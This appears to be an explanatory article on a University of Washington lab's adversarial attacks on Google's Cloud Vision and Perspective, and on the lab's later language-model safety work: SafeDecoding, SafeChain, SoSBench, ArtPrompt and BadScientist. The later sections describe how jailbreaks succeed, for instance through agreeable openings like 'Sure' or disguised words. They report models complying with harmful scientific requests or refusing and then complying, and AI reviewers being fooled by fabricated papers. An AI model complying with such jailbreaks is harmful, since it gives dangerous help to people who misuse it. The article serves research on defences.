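*Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) found that an ordinary change, rotating a picture far enough, also made Cloud Vision's labels less apt. Processing the rotated pictures before sending them mostly restored the original labels, much as filtering had done for noisy ones.

Two tests of Cloud Vision from 2025 had mixed results. In *Everywhere Attack*, Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025) tried to make the service return a label of their choice, which is harder than causing any error. They computed the changes on a model of their own, altering each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255, and relied on the same changes fooling Google's model. Their best method succeeded on 47 of 100 images, where success meant that the chosen label appeared anywhere in the returned list. The same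 method averaged 71% on four openly available models. *GreedyPixel* (2025) instead tried to lower the service's confidence in the correct label, which fell to zero in some of its examples.

The strongest result came in January 2026, when Liu, Zhang and colleagues fooled Cloud Vision on every ImageNet picture they tried (*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*). They changed each pixel value by at most 5% of its range, or about 13 steps out of 255. They needed an average of 19 queries per picture, compared with about three for the Washington lab, but their changes were far less visible.

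Their definition of success was also less strict, since it considered only the top label, whereas the Washington lab kept adding noise until every label was wrong. The gazelle image's top two labels were "mammal" at 92% and "gazelle" at 91%, so a very small change might be enough to alter the top label.

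## Poovendran's argument about hostile settings and the lab's later work on language models

In the University of Washington's news release on Perspective, Poovendran argued from the misspelled insults that developers usually design machine-learning systems "to yield the best performance in benign settings", but people attack those systems once they are in use, and the mismatch "can have devastating consequences". UW ECE repeated the point about benign settings word for word in its April 2017 release on Cloud Vision, so Poovendran evidently meant it to apply to more than one product.

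Poovendran argued that developers build and test these systems for ordinary inputs, but customers then use them where some people gain by defeating them. Easy changes that preserve an input's meaning are enough to do so. He concluded that developers should design for adversaries from the start.

### Testing the premises

The 2017 papers offer little direct evidence that Google tested its services only on ordinary inputs. Hosseini and colleagues call this an "implicit assumption" of learning models in general. They didn't know what tests Google had run, so Google could have known about the weaknesses and launched the services anyway.

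Hosseini's 2019 dissertation, which Poovendran supervised, gives better evidence that ordinary tests can mislead. Hosseini tested image-recognition networks on negatives, pictures with the brightness reversed, which people can usually still recognise. Networks that were about equally accurate on normal pictures differed greatly on negatives, so a developer could not have told them apart by the usual test score alone. In one experiment, Hosseini trained a network on handwritten digits and on negatives he had deliberately mislabelled, such as a nine labelled as a zero. The network gave 99.5% of new negatives the false label it had learned, so it could evidently treat a digit and its negative as unrelated shapes.

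The motive to defeat a system depends on how it is used. Trolls have an obvious reason to defeat Perspective when it screens comments. They have much less reason when a researcher uses it to study old posts, as *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) did, although some posts may contain misspellings meant to evade a platform's own filter. The motive was also weaker for the video service, since no known Google product relied on it.

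The evidence is strongest for the limited claim that some easily made changes can fool a machine-learning system. Hosseini's dissertation adds an example in which a program randomly shifts a picture's colours without changing the brightness of each pixel. A single random shift made VGG16, a standard network, mislabel more than 14% of the pictures, and after repeated tries it labelled only 5.7% correctly. The changes were often obvious, as with the noise on Cloud Vision's photographs, but a viewer could still recognise the object. This was a research network classifying small pictures into ten categories, so the figures don't apply to a commercial service.

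This evidence does not fully support the conclusion that developers must plan for adversaries from the start. Google could have added most of the lab's remedies later, including the noise filter, the random choice of video frames and the spell checker. But Jigsaw eventually dealt with the likely cause of the misspelling problem by building a different kind of model, and a company that expects trolls can avoid rebuilding by choosing such a model first.

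It is easier to defend the more modest conclusion that anyone who plans to rely on a system should first test it against people who want to defeat it. Nine comments are enough to support this, because even one attack that succeeds with little effort shows that the ordinary tests missed something.

### Did the attacks undermine usability?

Hosseini and colleagues wrote that the existence of adversarial examples "seriously undermines" the usability of systems that detect toxic comments, and Hosseini said much the same about Cloud Vision in the UW ECE release. The dissertation repeats the claim about Perspective alongside the original 2017 scores, although Gröndahl and colleagues had found in 2018 that most of the misspellings no longer worked.

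The claim is fair for a publisher that lets software approve comments unread, but much too strong for one whose moderators read every comment and use the scores only to decide what to read first. Even an automatic filter that a determined troll can evade will stop people who type insults without thinking about it.

Perspective's later history also counts against the stronger claim, because many people evidently found it usable for years after the lab had shown how to fool it. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) reports that news media around the world had adopted it, including Spain's El País, and that it had improved "in leaps and bounds" in response to criticism. In January 2025 *Polarized Patterns* still called it "a leading tool", while warning of its limitations and possible biases. Wide use doesn't show that a filter is secure, and Piedras and colleagues found "troubling shortcomings"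 in a version that Jigsaw had recently updated.

### A classifier that can decline to answer

Hosseini's dissertation opens with the three Google attacks and ends with a defence, a selective classifier that can decline to answer when an input seems unreliable. Perspective's model had given a score even to words it apparently didn't recognize. In medical diagnosis, declining might lead to another test for the patient, and a self-driving car could alert its driver to take over. A comment filter could presumably pass the comment to a moderator.

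Hosseini gave the network an extra category called "outlier". During training, a program altered pictures by random amounts up to a set maximum. The network learned to give slightly altered pictures their true label. For heavily altered ones, the program measured how much probability the network still gave the true label, then trained it to keep that share and assign the rest to "outlier". If the network gave "dog" a 70% probability for an altered picture of a dog, for example, the other 30% would go to "outlier" instead of "cat" or "horse".

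The table shows the results for handwritten digits (the MNIST collection) and small colour photographs (CIFAR10).

| Pictures | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under white-box attack | Accuracy under black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR10 | 81.0% | 52.4% | 94.7% |

Hosseini counted an attack as successful only if the network gave a wrong label, so declining to label a picture counted as a successful defence. A network that declined every picture would have had a perfect record against attacks but been useless, so accuracy on unaltered pictures is just as important. Designing the network to resist attacks reduced that accuracy, and it mislabelled or declined almost one in five unaltered colour photographs. The protection was also only partial, since an attacker with full knowledge of the network could still fool it on nearly half.

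### SafeDecoding

By 2024 the lab was working on jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) proposed a defence that acts during decoding, the step in which the model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) from a list ranked by probability. They noticed that when a jailbreak succeeds, an agreeable opening such as "Sure" has the highest probability, but "Sorry" is usually still near the top of the list, so a small change to the probabilities could turn the answer into a refusal.

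To find the direction of the push, they made a copy of the model and gave it extra safety training. They put 36 harmful requests to the original model, used GPT-4 to pick out the answers that properly refused, and trained the copy on those. When a user sends a prompt, both models calculate probabilities for the next token. The program considers only tokens that rank high on both lists, extending the lists until they have at least five in common. It then gives each of these tokens a new score:

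P(x) = p(x) + α[p′(x) − p(x)]

Here p(x) is the original model's probability for token x, p′(x) is the copy's, and α, which Xu and colleagues set to 3, is the strength of the adjustment. The program then rescales the scores to add up to 1.

The following example uses invented numbers and only three tokens.

| Token | Original model | Safety-trained copy | New score | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
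| "Sure" | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| "Sorry" | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| "The" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The copy alone would still have started with "Sure". The formula picks "Sorry" because it triples the difference that the safety training made. On a harmless prompt, the two models should mostly agree, so the scores hardly change.

The program does this only for the first two tokens, and the original model writes the rest as usual. Xu and colleagues relied on a 2023 finding by Andy Zou and colleagues that an agreeable opening is enough to draw out a harmful answer. Stopping after two tokens also saves computing time and makes the model less likely to be overcautious with ordinary users.

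Xu and colleagues tested the defense against six known types of jailbreak. On Vicuna, a small open model from 2023 with weak safety training, it cut the success rate of an attack called GCG from 100% to 4%, and none of the six attacks succeeded more than 9% of the time. On Llama 2, which had stronger safety training, GCG's success rate fell from 32% to zero. The defense slightly lowered both models' scores on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of how well a model follows instructions. Vicuna's score fell from 6.70 to 6.63 and Llama 2's from 6.38 to 6.07. Generating each token took 7% longer on Vicuna and 3% longer on Llama 2.

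These success rates may be too low, because the researchers counted an attack as failed if the answer contained a stock phrase of refusal. They also report that in 31 of 250 responses the model refused at first and then complied. They call this rare, but it is 12%, and phrase matching would count those responses as refusals. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the lab, compared four automatic safety checks with human judgements. Phrase matching was the least accurate, at 70.2%, although the test used a different kind of model with much longer answers.

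A second measure suggests that most of the improvement was real. GPT-4 rated the harm in each response from 1 (none) to 5, and Vicuna's average under GCG fell from 4.7 to 1.12. The researchers tested SafeDecoding against existing jailbreaks, so it is less clear how well it would work against an attacker who knew about it. Later research on safeguards that act while a model is writing includes *C-SafeGen* (2026), which cites SafeDecoding.

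### Reasoning models and scientific requests

SafeChain examines reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Jiang and colleagues tested 12 of them and found that changing only the decoding could again make a large difference to safety. When they made a small model in DeepSeek's R1 series skip its reasoning, the share of safe responses rose from 36.4% to 99.7% on 310 harmful requests and from 49.6% to 89.2% on a set of disguised requests.

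But skipping the reasoning gives up the main advantage of a reasoning model, so the researchers also retrained the model on 40,000 examples that included safe reasoning. Its score on a coding test stayed at about 39%, but only 53.4% of its responses to the 310 requests were safe. When they trained it instead on safe answers written by GPT-3.5, 95.2% of its responses were safe, but its coding score fell to 14.5%.

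In *SoSBench*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 26 models on 3,000 requests for dangerous help in six scientific fields. The requests were based on hazards named in laws and regulations. DeepSeek-R1 broke the study's safety policy in 84.9% of its responses, GPT-4.1 in 50.3% and GPT-5 in 20.4%. The lowest rate was 10.6%, for Claude 4 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. Developers have since replaced these models with newer ones.

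Poovendran's point about benign settings needs updating for models like these. Their developers had trained them to refuse harmful requests, and GPT-4.1 could score as low as zero violations on AdvBench, an older set of more general harmful requests. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because a different model judged the responses in each case. Still, the gap suggests that developers had prepared for misuse but tested too narrow a range of it.

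### Did the 2017 attacks prefigure this work?

Of the 2017 attacks, the misspelled insults most obviously resemble the lab's later work on language models. *ArtPrompt* (2024), another of the lab's studies, found that safety training can miss a word written in an unusual form. But a troll who types "idiiot" only needs Perspective to miss the insult, since the reader will understand it, while a jailbreak works only if the model itself interprets the request correctly and writes something harmful.

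The difference also affects how researchers measure success. In 2017 they could simply read the toxicity score, but a jailbreak produces text that a person or, more usually, another model has to judge. The lab has also returned to fooling models that give scores. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that AI reviewers gave acceptance-level scores to as many as 82% of fabricated research papers.

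SoSBench continued the practice of testing commercial products from outside, but SafeDecoding did not. It needs a model's token probabilities and a retrained copy of the model, and the researchers tested it only on open models.

SafeDecoding and the noise filter for Cloud Vision both leave the main model unchanged, but so do all six rival defences in Xu and colleagues' comparison, so this approach was not particular to the lab. One rival is closer to the noise filter because it cleans up the input, paraphrasing the prompt before the model answers. On Vicuna, paraphrasing cut GCG's success rate from 100% to 20%, but it also lowered the MT-Bench score to 5.76, a much larger loss than with SafeDecoding.

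Hosseini and colleagues suggested choosing video frames at random to make evasion harder. Xu and colleagues also planned to investigate randomness for this purpose in SafeDecoding, by choosing α and the number of adjusted tokens at random.

Poovendran's general argument about hostile settings also applies well to language models, but it was not new in 2017, since Barreno and colleagues had raised the question in 2006. Of the people who wrote the four Google papers, only Poovendran also worked on SafeDecoding, SafeChain, SoSBench or BadScientist. None of these later papers cites the Google attacks. BadScientist cites Mohammad Hosseini, who wrote about peer review and is not the Hosseini who worked on the Google papers. Poovendran does not appear to have publicly linked the two lines of work either, so the idea that the 2017 attacks led to the language-model work is an observer's interpretation.
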